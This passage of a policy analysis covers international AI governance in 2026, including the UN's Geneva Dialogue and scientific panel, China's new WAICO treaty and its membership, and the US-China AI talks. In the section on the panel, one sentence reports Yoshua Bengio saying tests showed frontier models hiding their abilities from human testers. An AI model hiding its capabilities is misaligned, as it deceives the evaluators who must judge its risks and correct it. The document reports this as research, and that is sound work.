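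The Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules and the panel's first report makes no policy recommendations, so "centralized control" is a poor description of what the UN has built. A second American worry is more plausible. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) explains that the White House would rather work with like-minded countries than give international bodies authority over standards that Russia and China could help shape. Even a forum without formal powers can make one government's vocabulary standard, and China has pressed hard for its own. But that is also a reason for American officials to attend and argue their position, since China can shape the discussion more easily without them.

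The American position is somewhat flexible. In June 2026 a State Department official saw value in coordinating with other countries on "real-world harms", Nextgov reported.

### How the panel chooses its members and its words

The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI came from more than 2,600 candidates, through an open call and an independent review, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Guterres then recommended them, and the Assembly appointed them for three years, until February 2029. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

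The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so a government could not reject one name without voting against all 40 or abstaining. Ukraine abstained because it had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said this person kept close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. Britain's representative asked the panel to publish its rules for weighing evidence and handling disagreements. Publishing them would help outsiders judge whether any member was protecting a government.

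A similar question arises about the panel's Chinese members. *李乐成出席联合国首届人工智能治理全球对话* (2026), an article in the newspaper 中国电子报 that drew on the industry ministry's social media channel and state television, reports that these scientists used their speeches at the Geneva meeting to publicise China's AI achievements, governance experience and contributions to the world. That is an odd task for people who serve in a personal capacity. However, the description may reflect what the ministry wanted from them more than what they said. Expecting scientists to promote government policy is also different from taking pride in them, which open governments do as well. The UAE Mission to the UN did so too when it praised the work of an Emirati member, Tuka AlHanai.

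A better test is whether members from closed states weakened the panel's findings, which they could have done because the panel works by consensus. Ressa described the report to the Geneva meeting as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", saying it contained only what all 40 members could accept.

The members who presented the report were still fairly blunt. Bengio said there was no known technical guarantee that AI would follow human instructions, and that tests had shown frontier models hiding their abilities from human testers. The working group on technical progress complained that safety checks depend on developers' goodwill rather than rigorous outside audits. The speaker for the working group on human rights and democracy warned that AI-made persuasion could make it harder for citizens to hold governments to account and lead towards authoritarianism. A panel with Chinese, Emirati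 and Russian-nominated members therefore did address the subject, although nobody outside the panel knows what the members cut to reach agreement.

### Geneva, July 2026

The first full session of the Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres told the opening ceremony that 193 nations were taking part. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the co-chairs later counted delegations from 163 countries, with over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government. About 30 member states apparently sent no delegation.

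Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He also proposed a child safety pledge under which no company would offer children an AI system without child-specific testing and independent oversight. Although the Dialogue excludes military AI, he repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

China sent its minister of industry and information technology, Li Lecheng, who made three proposals:

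1. All countries should have an equal right to develop AI and benefit from it. Li repeated Xi's formula about size, strength and social system, and offered help with capacity-building, especially to developing countries.
2. Countries should cooperate on open-source AI, which Li called a shared asset for humanity. He named the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as examples that had made AI cheaper to adopt.
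3. Countries should build frameworks, standards and norms together on the basis of broad consensus, balancing development and safety. Li mentioned ethics reviews of technology as one tool.

He then invited the delegates to Shanghai, where China would host its own AI conference from 17 July and was preparing to found an AI organisation.

The first two proposals offer poorer countries something they can use and help Chinese companies find users abroad. The third is vague. Li acknowledged "unforeseen" risks but proposed no threshold, outside test or duty to report accidents, and he did not take up Guterres's request for common methods of verification. Speakers had only a few minutes each, so any single omission is weak evidence. But these omissions fit China's record at the summits, where it endorsed general warnings and stayed out of the texts on testing.

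Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that Jia Guide, China's ambassador in Geneva, defined digital sovereignty as countries' ability to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides. This definition is unusual because sovereignty in Chinese statements often means that outsiders should not interfere in how a government rules at home. Jia's version is about the freedom to buy Chinese products, and a democracy under American pressure could easily agree with it.

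The United States attended, but at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, emphasised adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

Not all other closed states followed China's line. The Emirati minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, said history had taught people to avoid tyranny through the separation of power, decentralisation and an independent judiciary. He was talking about who controls AI, and by separating power he meant giving many people access to AI. V-Dem classifies the United Arab Emirates as a closed autocracy. The prime minister of Eswatini, an absolute monarchy, called voluntary principles insufficient and asked for enforceable rules "that can be audited". This goes well beyond anything the United States would accept,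 but Eswatini has no frontier AI companies that would be subject to such audits.

### What the co-chairs wrote down

The outcome of the conference was a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. But Xinhua, China's state news agency, wrote in *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) that the conference "has called for" an inclusive and beneficial system of governance.

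The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs found. First, AI has great promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity. Second, gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit. Third, developers and governments must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system. Fourth, no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

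None of the four items on the list concerns loss of control or the testing of frontier models, although the panel had raised both at the opening session. The list does include human rights, and China, Russia and the Gulf states were all entitled to object from the floor. But the text is two ambassadors' account of other people's views and commits nobody, so it is weak evidence that closed states have accepted anything.

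The consultations before the meeting suggest that the lower priority given to safety had more to do with countries' lack of frontier models than with closed political systems. They drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to ITU. Most other groups put safety first. Governments of every political type took part, and most of them rule countries that build no frontier models. Indonesia, which holds competitive elections, stated the governments' priority most clearly when its minister asked for "capacity before compliance".

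### How states limit who else is in the room

Forums open to all states don't automatically admit people who might contradict those states. Civic groups that want regular access to UN meetings usually apply for consultative status with the Economic and Social Council. A committee of 19 governments handles the applications, and any member can push a decision back to a later session by asking the applicant more questions. A hostile government can therefore keep delaying an application without winning a vote.

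In 2016 the committee denied accreditation to the Committee to Protect Journalists, an American group that defends press freedom. China and Russia were among the ten governments that voted against the group, and the full council reversed the decision two months later. This is good evidence that closed states use accreditation against their critics, but they aren't the only ones. South Africa also voted against the group, and for about fifteen years India's questions held up the application of the International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination.

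A reluctant state can also use consensus to limit outside groups. When diplomats negotiate the rules for a new forum, a government can ask for fewer speaking slots or a tighter guest list in return for not calling a vote. The EU made participation by outside groups one of its main aims in the 2025 negotiations. Its Geneva statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), called their presence "equally important" to that of UN members.

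The Geneva meeting was fairly open by UN standards. One of the co-chairs said that nobody had been "set aside", and the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* praised both co-chairs for bringing in diverse groups but recommended making the second session more inclusive. In the closing plenary, a speaker from the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of civic groups, asked for red lines on rights and warned that controls on surveillance were at risk. Switzerland's minister, speaking for the Freedom Online Coalition, also raised arbitrary surveillance. Like-minded governments such as the coalition's members can argue for their positions in a universal forum without excluding anyone.

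Time was the more obvious constraint. On the first day, the organisers took five speakers from the floor and switched off microphones after three minutes. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* records that the co-chairs apologised on the second day to governments that had not been able to speak.

Opening the Geneva Dialogue to more participants also can't help groups that aren't allowed to exist at home. Chinese companies, universities and official associations can all send people. But an independent Chinese organisation that investigated the government's use of AI and reported its findings to foreign diplomats would be in trouble with the Chinese authorities long before the UN considered its registration.

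### The case for a forum with everyone in it

The best argument for the UN route has more to do with the countries that own almost none of the technology than with China. Tanner and colleagues cite the panel's estimate that the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. Ressa told the ministers in Geneva that most of their countries cannot yet test or audit AI systems, or govern them on their own terms.

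These countries know about harms that richer governments may miss. Ressa described how machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". An error like this seems unlikely to reach the agenda of a G7 meeting. Ministers also made practical requests. Cambodia's minister asked for help training regulators and for cooperation on monitoring incidents, so that one country could learn from another's accidents.

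Guy Ryder, the UN's head of policy, rightly argued that no other institution can bring all 193 countries into the conversation. Poorer states can also have a voice elsewhere. Many developing countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, for example, though they went to New Delhi as India's guests and discussed India's agenda. At the UN, developing countries can vote on whether a forum exists and what it discusses, and together they have a majority.

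But they don't always speak separately from the closed states. The United Arab Emirates, a rich monarchy with large AI ambitions, aligned itself with the Group of 77 and China in a statement to the panel. When a bloc position combines Malawi's need for electricity with China's objections to foreign interference, it is difficult for outsiders to separate the two. In Geneva, Britain, Germany and other open societies offered money, research partnerships or expertise. If they deliver, poorer governments will have less reason to accept the bloc's whole position.

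Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a Brookings discussion disagreed about the value of the Geneva meeting. More than one saw it as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion there abstract and the path forward unclear.

The second session will be in New York in May 2027, possibly on the 3rd and 4th, with another report from the panel. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that the Dialogue's current mandate covers only this one further session, although Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025) described it as an annual meeting. More than 500 written submissions asked for the process to continue. Governments will have to decide whether to extend it, and the United States can again demand a vote.

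## The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva Dialogue closed, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that will be headquartered in the city. China, which had been a guest at the Bletchley Park summit, hosted the signing.

### From guest to founder

Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 was a set of principles with no institution behind it. It supported sovereignty and the equal right to develop AI, and objected to technological monopolies, unilateral coercive measures, and "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' progress in AI. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese technical standards, treats the 2023 text as the groundwork for WAICO in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI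 Cooperation*. It stresses two of the principles: respect for each state's sovereignty over how it uses AI, and the development of AI as a global public good under the UN.

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, where he also presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan. According to Basu's Carnegie Endowment essay *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026), the plan has thirteen points on matters such as safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development, and names the UN as the "main channel" for governance. The proposal for the organisation gave few administrative details. According to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), the foreign ministry had described it as a response to the wishes of the Global South and a way to narrow the gap in access to AI.

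Xi took the idea to the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in South Korea that November. In June 2026 the government was "stepping up preparations", according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Yet Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that before the day of the signing, no country had formally announced it would join. Either China negotiated quietly or many governments decided late.

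Some countries sent senior officials to the signing ceremony. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, and a deputy chief of staff to Vladimir Putin. Guterres attended for the UN. Another eight countries signed on 30 and 31 July, mostly through their embassies, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

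### What the founding agreement contains

The agreement is a treaty, unlike the summit declarations and UN resolutions. Its text is public. SESEC cites a copy on the policy site Digital Watch, and Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has described it article by article (2026).

Article 2 sets four aims:

1. to develop AI that is "human-centric" and available to all;
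2. to expand cooperation and create an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for developing AI;
3. to make AI technologies and services more accessible;
4. to address AI's risks together and promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy.

Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions. WAICO is to match members that need AI products or skills with members that can supply them, and help countries build capacity. It is to coordinate members' development strategies, rules and technical standards, support open-source AI, and work with other international organisations. It is also to promote "convergence" with the UN's work on AI governance.

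These functions do not include testing models, inspecting companies or receiving accident reports. The fourth aim would allow such work, and the Council, the decision-making body, can set up subsidiary bodies. But the drafters detailed supply, training and standards and left safety as a general aim. Human rights do not appear among the aims and functions that Magliveras lists. China had endorsed human rights wording at Bletchley and in Paris, but others drafted those texts, so a text that China itself sponsored is probably better evidence of what it would choose to write.

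The Council consists of the member states and meets in plenary once a year. It elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". A Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. Magliveras describes no veto or extra vote for China.

The Council can make decisions only if at least two-thirds of the members attend. It must seek consensus, and only if every effort fails can two-thirds of the members "present and voting" decide instead. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision among the original 29 signatories. This appears to be a mistake, since the quorum would be 20 and two-thirds of 20, rounded up, is 14.

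| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends and all vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

The row for three members matters because the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that a single vote could then decide for the whole organisation. That could happen if two members attended and one abstained, assuming that an abstention doesn't count as a vote, but if both voted, they would have to agree. His larger worry is still sound. Although formally an international organisation, WAICO could for some time be an arrangement between China and two partners. A low threshold gets the organisation started quickly, and the first members would write the rules of procedure that later members inherit.

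Members pay annual contributions, which the Council sets using the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency. That system has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. The Council can also accept money from governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, provided that it does not distort WAICO's purposes. WAICO can also earn revenue from cooperative projects, which Magliveras takes to mean that it may sell services. A Chinese AI company, or one from any other country, could therefore help pay for a body that coordinates technical standards and brings buyers and sellers of AI together.

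Any state can apply to join without meeting political or technical criteria, and the Council approves applications. A member can leave with at least a year's notice but still owes its unpaid contributions. The Council can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, according to SESEC, whose summary doesn't mention observer status for civic groups. Campaigners may therefore have no chance to speak in Shanghai, although they had three minutes to do so in Geneva.

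Many details of how WAICO works are still missing. The agreement doesn't specify the chairperson's powers, each member's contribution or how the Council will use the postal classes. SESEC wrote after the July signings that the organisation was still settling its leadership.

### Who signed

The table lists the 37 countries that signed in July, following SESEC's grouping, which counts Russia as Asian.

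| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
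| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Most of the signatories have closed political systems by the measures used earlier. Freedom House has for years rated China, Russia, Vietnam, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, Laos, Myanmar and the four Central Asian signatories Not Free. V-Dem's definition of a closed autocracy fits the one-party states (China, Cuba, Laos and Vietnam) and the sultanates of Brunei and Oman.

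A country's political system is a poor guide to whether it joined the organization. The signatories include Brazil, South Africa and Dominica, which Freedom House has long rated Free, and Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia and Serbia, which it has rated Partly Free in recent years. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both closed states, did not sign in July. Neither did India or Singapore, though Singapore's neighbours Malaysia and Indonesia did. A better guide may be whether a country wants help with AI and is on good terms with Beijing.

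The more open members could make WAICO easier to observe. Brazil's constitution requires Congress to approve treaties, so a Brazilian government that wants to ratify the agreement will have to defend it in public. Journalists in Brasília or Pretoria can ask how their delegates voted and publish the answer, which nobody could do if the Council included only states like Laos and Belarus.

SESEC repeats an estimate by a Chinese centre for scientific exchange that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The estimate is high, since their share of the world's population is closer to 40%. More than two-fifths of those people live in China.

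### The norms in Xi's speech

Xi addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after the signing. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive*, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), divides his argument into four points: countries should share AI openly; recognise its risks and keep it under human control; include everyone and let civilisations learn from one another; and write new rules and technical standards by consensus, with an important role for the UN, which Xi called "true multilateralism".

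Sovereignty underlies most of this. In Chinese usage, it covers a state's right to choose its AI suppliers, which Jia Guide had stressed in Geneva, and its right to regulate AI at home as it sees fit. According to SESEC's summary, the Shanghai agreement includes respect for sovereignty and for "civilizational diversity". In this sense, a government speaks for its civilisation. If a foreign diplomat objects to facial recognition at a protest, the government can reply that its civilisation weighs order and liberty differently, and the protesters can't dispute this within the organization because they have no seat there.

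Non-interference follows from sovereignty. The 2023 Initiative opposed using AI to intervene in other countries' internal affairs, social systems or social order. Part of this would appeal to any government, since none wants foreign deepfakes in its elections. But "social order" is a broad term, and an official in a closed state could apply it to a foreign chatbot that accurately answers questions about a massacre.

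Development comes next, and Xi made several offers on it. China will provide 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes for developing countries over five years. Spread evenly across WAICO's other 37 members, that would be about 27 places per country per year, and developing countries outside WAICO are included in the offer too. Training on that scale would be useful to a small ministry but wouldn't give a country an AI industry. China will also set up centres for applying AI with six regional groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN. Xi also offered an AI weather-warning system called MAZU, BRICS Africa Channel reported.

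The objection to exclusive groups is aimed mainly at the United States and its allies. Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", which The Strategist interprets as an attack on American limits on China's access to AI technology. He also warned against a "new historical injustice in AI", according to *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies. That wording presents a dispute over chips between two large powers as a grievance that countries such as Zambia might share.

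The objection has some force. Many countries have no say in Washington's export rules but have to live with them, and the like-minded sessions at Bletchley and Seoul left out most of the world. The objection is weaker against the rules themselves, since a government may have good reasons to keep a rival's army from buying its best chips. China also restricts strategic goods, and The Strategist cites its controls on rare earths, the metals that many electronic devices need.

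### What WAICO is for

Guterres gave WAICO its most valuable endorsement. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". His presence makes it hard to describe WAICO as simply a rival to the UN, although China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which follows a report by the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes it as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. Both descriptions can be true, because WAICO isn't part of the UN but one of its functions is to align its work with the UN's. Guterres's remarks, at least as Xinhua quotes them, support wider participation in governance, but few are specific to WAICO and they barely address the agreement's terms.

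The prospect of access to AI probably attracts many members to WAICO. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, shares this view. On present evidence, WAICO looks to her like a way to group AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, and she thinks it may be a mistake to see it mainly as a body that sets norms. She adds that China may seem the steadier partner after a year in which Washington briefly required licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models. The interest in access fits the priority that governments gave to capacity-building in the Geneva consultations.

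It also explains why a democracy would sign. Brazil gives up almost nothing by joining a body that cannot inspect it and it can leave with a year's notice. In return, it gets a vote on standards and perhaps cheaper AI. But the members' limited technical capacity leaves them little bargaining power. SESEC compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and leaves open whether the organisation will lead to real pluralism or to members adopting Chinese standards by default.

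Basu argues that for years China spread its influence by selling equipment, such as 5G networks and facial recognition systems, and left the debate over norms largely to others. He sees WAICO as part of a turn to rules and institutions, made while the United States cuts its cyber diplomacy and leaves bodies such as the Freedom Online Coalition. He expects China to build a preliminary consensus among WAICO's members and then use it to coordinate their positions at the UN.

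The first half of Basu's argument is well supported, since the sequence from the 2023 Initiative to the 2024 UN resolution, the Action Plan and the treaty fits a deliberate pivot. Another of his claims is out of date. In May 2026 he wrote that developing countries had not backed the institutions China was proposing, but within three months more than thirty had signed. His explanation for their caution may still hold: these countries take what is useful from several powers without adopting any one power's ideology. Kenya or Indonesia, for example, could belong to WAICO and still vote for human rights wording at the UN in New York.

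The Strategist is harsher, calling China's efforts "largely self-serving" and aimed at catching up technologically and exporting illiberal values. On catching up, it quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who says China wants access to foreign models, talent, chips and research "because that is what it needs at this stage". That is plausible, and China could use the agreement's phrase "non-discriminatory environment" to argue against export controls, as it could the similar phrase in its 2024 UN resolution. But self-interest is a weak objection to a treaty, because the other members can benefit too. Britain also wanted something from the Bletchley summit.

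The second charge is more serious but so far has less evidence. The Strategist says that the norms China exports will ignore human and political rights, but it cites no clause in the agreement. Basu suggests this could happen if, for example, a language model from a Chinese company censored material on the right to protest wherever people used it. Anyone can already download such models without WAICO, but its support for open-source AI and its matching of suppliers with buyers could speed their spread. Blablová similarly expects norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents.

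In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, describes a slower mechanism in which institutions train officials, convene governments and set technical standards, and gradually change what people regard as normal practice. WAICO's members could carry Chinese approaches into more important forums, so WAICO would not need to replace any existing forum. Caster is especially concerned about Serbia, a European state that he says is lending early legitimacy to an alternative to rights-based governance. But he calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" for now. His mechanism is plausible, but its effects would take years to appear, and by then it would be hard to separate WAICO's influence from what these governments wanted anyway, since many of them restricted speech and watched their critics long before they joined.

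In the same collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero argues that China wants to make models that anyone can download the global default and so undercut the American companies that charge for access. But free models earn little, and Chinese developers may run short of the money they need to keep up. If she is right, WAICO's matching service could matter more to Chinese companies than its work on rules, because it might find them paying customers.

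The Strategist doubts that WAICO will achieve much. It cites the treaty against weapons in space that China and Russia proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014, which won little support. The comparison is unconvincing because a weapons treaty asks states to give something up, while WAICO mostly offers them benefits. For the same reason, WAICO's 37 signatures are less impressive than they look.

Basu's prediction will be the easiest to check. WAICO's members will make up about a fifth of the General Assembly when governments decide whether to extend the UN Dialogue beyond its New York session in May 2027. Basu will have been right if those members arrive with common wording that first appeared in Shanghai. If Brazil and Belarus disagree as they usually do, WAICO will look more like the container that Blablová describes.

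### Ratification and activity since July

On 6 November 2026, the standing committee of China's legislature approved the agreement, making China the first country to ratify it (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Beijing Daily published the full decision, which is one sentence long. At the same meeting, the committee removed Li Lecheng as minister of industry and information technology, for reasons Xinhua's report does not give. Li had invited the Geneva delegates to Shanghai in July.

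Three days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that 38 countries were now founding members, one more than had signed by the end of July. In Xinhua's account, he did not name the newcomer or mention a second ratification. He said China would press ahead with getting the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South, and that more countries were welcome to join. A commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily praised China for ratifying in under four months.

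The title "founding member" therefore overstates the status of the other 37. They have signed a treaty that does not bind them until they ratify it, and WAICO needed two more ratifications after China's before it could exist in law. Guo announced no Council meeting, budget or head of the Secretariat. The first sign of how much say the other members will have may be the rules of procedure, and whether China waits for more than two of them to ratify before the Council adopts those rules.

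## The talks between the United States and China

The United States has not joined the new organisation in Shanghai, and it sent only working-level officials to the UN meeting in Geneva. It has been more willing to talk to China directly. American and Chinese officials met once in 2024 to discuss AI. They discussed it again in 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen within about six months.

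### The Geneva meeting of May 2024

Xi and Joe Biden, then the American president, agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. According to the two governments' own accounts, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

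No second round followed, and neither government seems to have explained why in public. The complaints suggest that the Chinese had little to gain by coming back, because American officials had said beforehand that their technology controls were not up for negotiation. Biden's term then ended in January 2025. He and Xi had agreed in late 2024 that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but Malay Mail (2026) reported that little further cooperation followed. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* calls the gap a two-year freeze.

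### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026. The following Tuesday, the Chinese foreign ministry announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had made no formal announcement by then. When a Fox News interviewer asked Trump whether he and Xi had agreed on guardrails, he said they had talked about it.

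Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two "AI superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", Semafor reported. By non-state actors, officials usually mean criminals and terrorists. This is an easy subject for rivals to discuss because neither government has to accuse the other of anything. But Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models, so a strict rule against letting criminals have powerful models would hurt them more than it would hurt American companies that keep their models on their own servers.

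American media named three subjects for the summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors (The Wire China). Neither government confirmed them. The summit produced no schedule, working group or signed text, according to The Next Web.

Semafor found that American views on the talks did not divide neatly by party. Some people saw value in a channel but were wary of trusting China, and others thought a dialogue could backfire. Researchers who favoured talks mostly wanted them limited in scope. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposed discussing extreme risks, beginning with how to test models for them. It compared these tests to crash tests for cars, except that an AI model changes after release as developers update it and users discover new abilities. Tests in both countries are still immature and mostly unstandardised,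 so each side could learn something without giving anything away.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* sets out a similar plan with more attention to who should attend. It proposes that technical experts in the two governments meet often and share research on assessing and reducing the risks of models. They would not bargain, and red lines or limits on releasing models would wait until the two sides had built some trust. The 2026 talks have gone differently because trade negotiators lead them.

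### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent met a Chinese delegation led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, days before Xi's state visit. The meeting, the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations, covered AI as well as tariffs and investment. The Americans proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

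Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry later called this the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". Diplomats and security officials had already held a dialogue on AI in Geneva, outside that mechanism. Bessent and He meet regularly and report to their presidents, so AI has a better chance of staying on the agenda than it had in 2024. But when officials discuss AI safety in the same talks as soybeans, tariffs and chips, either side can withhold cooperation on safety to get a better deal on something else. Trade officials also don't usually know how to test an AI model.

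Trump hosted Xi in Washington from 24 September. Late on the 25th, the White House published the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to its sentences on AI, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and had agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents.

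China did not comment at first, but by that Saturday both governments had announced the channel and a plan to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The incident channel is the best-documented result of the talks because both governments announced it, whereas only one has given an account of much of what came later.

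### One dialogue with two names

The White House wrote that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump says he prefers the term because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". His administration uses the term for AI in general, whereas researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human.

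Chinese officials have not adopted the term in their published English texts. The foreign ministry announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Chinese state media still wrote "artificial intelligence" in November. Perhaps Xi agreed that Americans could use whatever term they preferred. The difference could matter because an official who takes "SI incident" literally might not report an accident with an ordinary model.

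The table compares what each government has said about the Washington and Shenzhen meetings.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Discuss risks and benefits; prevent misuse and abuse together |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | November 2026 |
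| Incident channel | Announced in September; Bessent described it again in November | Announced in September; missing from the Shenzhen readout |
| Testing models before release | Bessent expects to exchange methods | Not listed |
| Human control | Human judgment in command; humans involved in military decisions | AI "always remains under human control" |
| Guardrails | "Joint guardrails", according to Trump | Not mentioned |

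*'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) describes China's readout of the Washington talks, which contains the line about misuse and abuse. That line is close to what Bessent had wanted in May. The largest difference between the readout and Bessent's account is testing before release, the part of the agenda that most resembles the summit texts China did not join. The readout doesn't mention such testing, but this doesn't prove that China refused it, since readouts leave out a great deal. However, Bessent was describing what he expected, and Chinese officials have not publicly confirmed it.

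### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

On 10 November, Bessent told a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he wanted the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to open a direct channel for alerts (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance this work, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, according to the same article, Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

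Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI's "safety risks" and to keep AI under human control. The readout doesn't mention the dialogue, the channel or the testing of models, and it doesn't quote Trump on AI. A longer English version, which Xinhua published within the hour, has "security risks" instead of "safety risks". Presumably both translate *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, so Xi may have meant threats to the state as well as faulty models.

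The American account of the meeting came mainly from remarks to journalists, and the White House does not seem to have published a fact sheet like September's. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, another promise on military AI.

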